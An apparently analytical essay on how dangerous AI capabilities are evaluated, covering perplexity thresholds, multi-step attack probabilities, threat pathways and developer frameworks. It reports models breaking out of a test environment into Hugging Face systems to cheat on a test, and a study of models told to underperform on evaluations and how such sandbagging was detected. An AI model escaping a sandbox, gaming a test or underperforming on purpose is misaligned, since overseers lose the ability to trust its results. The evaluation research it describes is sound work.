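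In late 2026 OpenAI went further towards a single number. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. As the basis for these thresholds it suggests perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

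$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better.

Developers can measure perplexity during training, before ordinary benchmarks are informative, so it is a reasonable way to decide when to start testing, but a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost much of their hazardous biology knowledge while their general scores hardly changed, and perplexity on general text probably wouldn't have shown the loss either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει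 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

Even a correlation of 0.9 between two measures doesn't show that a fix for one carries over to the other. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous biology questions and wants credit for chemistry as well has to test chemistry before and after the training, against a control. Carry-over varied even within one model in the refusal experiments on Gemma, where switching off the features for one kind of request left refusals of the other kind intact at one layer and weakened them at another.

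### Three steps, two models

Suppose an attack has three steps, and all of them must succeed. Model A succeeds at the steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while model B succeeds at each with probability 0.6. Model A has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.60. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.216$$

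Model B is more than twice as likely to succeed, so the average ranks the two models the wrong way round.

Ranking models by the product of their three scores is equivalent to ranking them by the average of the scores' logarithms. Converted back from logarithms, that average is 0.43 for model A and 0.60 for model B. The ranking therefore depends on the scale used for averaging. *General capability* argues that benchmark scores have no natural scale, since they can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. When an attack needs every step, however, the logarithmic scale is appropriate because the success probabilities of independent steps multiply.

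Small differences in the success rate per step become large differences over a long chain of steps. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes ten in a row 35% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that succeeds at 95% of steps.

The product is the right score if the attacker needs every step, gets one attempt at each and has no other help. Changing those conditions can reverse the ranking again:

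| Conditions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each step, no help | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| The attacker does the third step alone, with a 0.9 chance of success | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| The attacker can try the third step ten times | 0.53 | 0.36 |

An attacker who has both models can use A for the first two steps and B for the third, which gives 0.49, more than either model achieves alone with one attempt. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this case, because developers usually test models one at a time. (The last row of the table assumes that the ten attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge, the tenth attempt will fail too.)

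No single number works for all these attackers, so an evaluator who doesn't know who will use the model should report the three probabilities separately. A third model with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has the same average and the same product as model A, but an attacker who can do the third step has a 73% chance of succeeding with model A and only an 8% chance with this one. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves more generally that two models can have the same benchmark total and different abilities if the questions depend on more than one ability.

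### When the steps depend on each other

Steps are often not independent. The general formula uses the chance of each step given success at the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

An evaluator who tests each step separately learns $P(2)$ but not $P(2 \mid 1)$. Suppose half of all targets are easy and half are hard, and model B succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 on easy targets and 0.3 on hard ones. Its average at each step is still 0.6. But it completes all three steps of the attack on 73% of easy targets and 3% of hard ones, or 38% overall. Multiplying the averages gives only 22%, because it ignores that a target is more likely to be easy if the first step succeeded, which makes the later steps more likely to succeed too.

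Success at one step can also make a later step harder. For example, a model might gain access quickly by methods that set off alarms, which makes it harder to stay hidden.

Even without knowing how the steps depend on each other, the evaluator can put limits on the result:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2) \;\leq\; P(\text{all three}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, p_2, p_3)$$

For model A the range is 0 to 0.1, and for model B it is 0 to 0.6. The minimum is therefore a cautious estimate for a single attempt without help. It is close to the truth if a model that manages the hardest step almost always manages the rest. It is also the better choice when the scores are levels, such as "novice" and "expert", because levels can't be multiplied. But the minimum is cautious only about how the steps depend on each other. If an attacker can supply the weak step, the minimum is far too low, as the second row of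 the table shows.

The surest way to deal with dependence is to test the whole chain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both single skills and complete simulated attacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind the best closed models on the narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on the full attack. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or long-term planning, so tests of the parts are still needed.

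### Threat pathways

Evaluators need a threat model to choose the steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the route to an attack as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The rungs are what the attacker needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. On this view, a capability is dangerous if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible route to harm, regardless of how impressive it looks on its own.

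A model that explains uranium enrichment is almost no help to a person with no centrifuges, but it may greatly help a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. The same score therefore means different things for different attackers, as in the second row of the earlier table.

CSIS lists what an evaluation should record:

- the harm and the threshold for it
- the attacker, and what that attacker already has
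- the obstacle that the model weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

Two biology studies show why the remaining obstacles belong on the list. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what newer ones can do, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Still, an evaluator who measured only the protocols would have reported a large increase in risk.

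Some pathways include a propensity as well as capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to obtain information that helped them cheat on a test. CSIS treats this as a case of dangerous capability combined with misalignment. The models needed both the skill to break in and the tendency to do so without instructions. Averaging a capability score with an alignment score would hide this combination, because a very good result on one could cancel a very bad result on the other.

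### Separate thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's published criteria for tracking a risk follow this logic, and none of them concerns correlation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irreversible.

Within a category, though, a threshold can combine several skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity can, given suitable tools and access, discover new vulnerabilities and work out attacks on many well-defended targets without a human directing the individual steps. The model must therefore be good at finding flaws, exploiting them, and working autonomously. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but useless at exploiting them would not qualify, even if its average score across the three skills were high.

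OpenAI also divides the same risks differently for different readers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and elsewhere, covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Preparedness Framework has a separate category for AI self-improvement but none for manipulation. The categories partly reflect what regulators ask for, so they are not evidence about which capabilities belong together inside a model.

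Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is another framework of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance. Such frameworks typically set a threshold for helping people with basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. The ability to do AI research needs a separate threshold, both in OpenAI's framework and in general, because its danger lies mainly in speeding up the development of further models.

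AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives separate results for each field. It compares models with PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology, rates cyber tasks by the years of experience they require, and measures autonomy by the length of software tasks in hours. These scales are different, so there is no obvious way to average them.

AISI is stricter still in its comparison of open and closed models, where it says that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber results. This caution seems reasonable even though general benchmarks correlate strongly, because open and closed models come from different developers with different training data. A lag of four to seven months in cyber skills could easily be two months or a year in biology. Even within cybersecurity, the comparison depends on the model and the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by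 a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later open model, beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the best American models at exploiting flaws.

### What separate categories cost

Separate categories let a developer match safeguards to the danger. This matters because safeguards can require substantial computing power. The Next Web puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A developer that used one total score might apply such safeguards to a model with no unusual cyber skill, or omit them from a model that was strong only in cybersecurity. CSIS gives another reason to expect uneven progress. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, and training favours skills that a program can check, such as coding, whereas biological attacks still require materials and laboratory work.

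This approach requires more testing. Automated tests are fairly cheap, and AISI paid roughly \$85 for one run of its long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Trials with people are much slower and need experts. If evaluators followed CSIS's advice to compare novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without a model, three fields would require 24 groups.

Evaluators cannot test every combination. The fourteen capabilities in the European code form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. Evaluators have to use threat models to narrow the list, and those models can be wrong about which obstacle matters. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an AI model that is bad at inventing new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested.

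More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Stricter thresholds would reduce that chance, but the evaluator would miss more dangerous models.

Developers can reduce the effort of testing by starting with quick comparisons against earlier models. If these don't rule out a danger, they can test the skills that experts consider bottlenecks, and simulate the whole attack only if no bottleneck remains. They can also use shorter tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each of their three factors with 25 questions, using less than 2% of the full set in total. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit the model were enough to estimate the full score. Short tests make it easier to test separate categories often, but they have all the faults of the longer tests they replace.

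### A decision procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether biology tests can stand in for chemistry tests, or whether to merge the two into one score.

1. **State the purpose.** If the score is for a general summary, correlation is enough and the developer can stop after step 2, apart from reporting residuals. If biology is to replace chemistry in a safety decision, all the steps below apply. If the worry is an attack that needs both, the developer should write down the attacker and the steps, then test the whole chain. The correlation doesn't matter in that case.

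2. **Check the correlation within comparable models.** These should resemble the new model in scale, date and training, and should come from the same developer if there are enough of them. Each subject needs at least two tests, with different formats and judges. If biology and chemistry still correlate at about 0.9, a low biology score can excuse a model from chemistry tests when it is far below the threshold. Near the threshold it can't.

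3. **Test spillover.** The developer changes biology alone, for example by filtering the training data of a small model, and compares chemistry with a control. If chemistry hardly moves, a low biology score in a filtered model is no evidence about chemistry. The developer should also try the reverse, because spillover can run in one direction only.

4. **Report residuals beside the composite.** A residual is the actual score minus the score that the composite predicts. If a model's composite predicts 60% in chemistry and the model gets 78%, the residual is 18 points. Where residuals normally have a standard deviation of 6 points, that is a reason to investigate, even if the composite looks ordinary.

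   Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual questions. They told models to behave with unusual caution during a test, either throughout or only on some questions. A check for improbable patterns of answers caught at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Comparing the overall score with the model's earlier score caught 84% of the uniform cases. The evaluator therefore needs both the composite and the residuals. (The models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.)

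5. **Recheck when training methods change.** New data filters, a new kind of reinforcement learning, or training on another model's answers can all break an old correlation. So can a new ability, such as operating a computer, that the old tests never covered. The developer should decide in advance which changes trigger a new check and how large a jump in scores does. Until the check is complete, it should test biology and chemistry separately.
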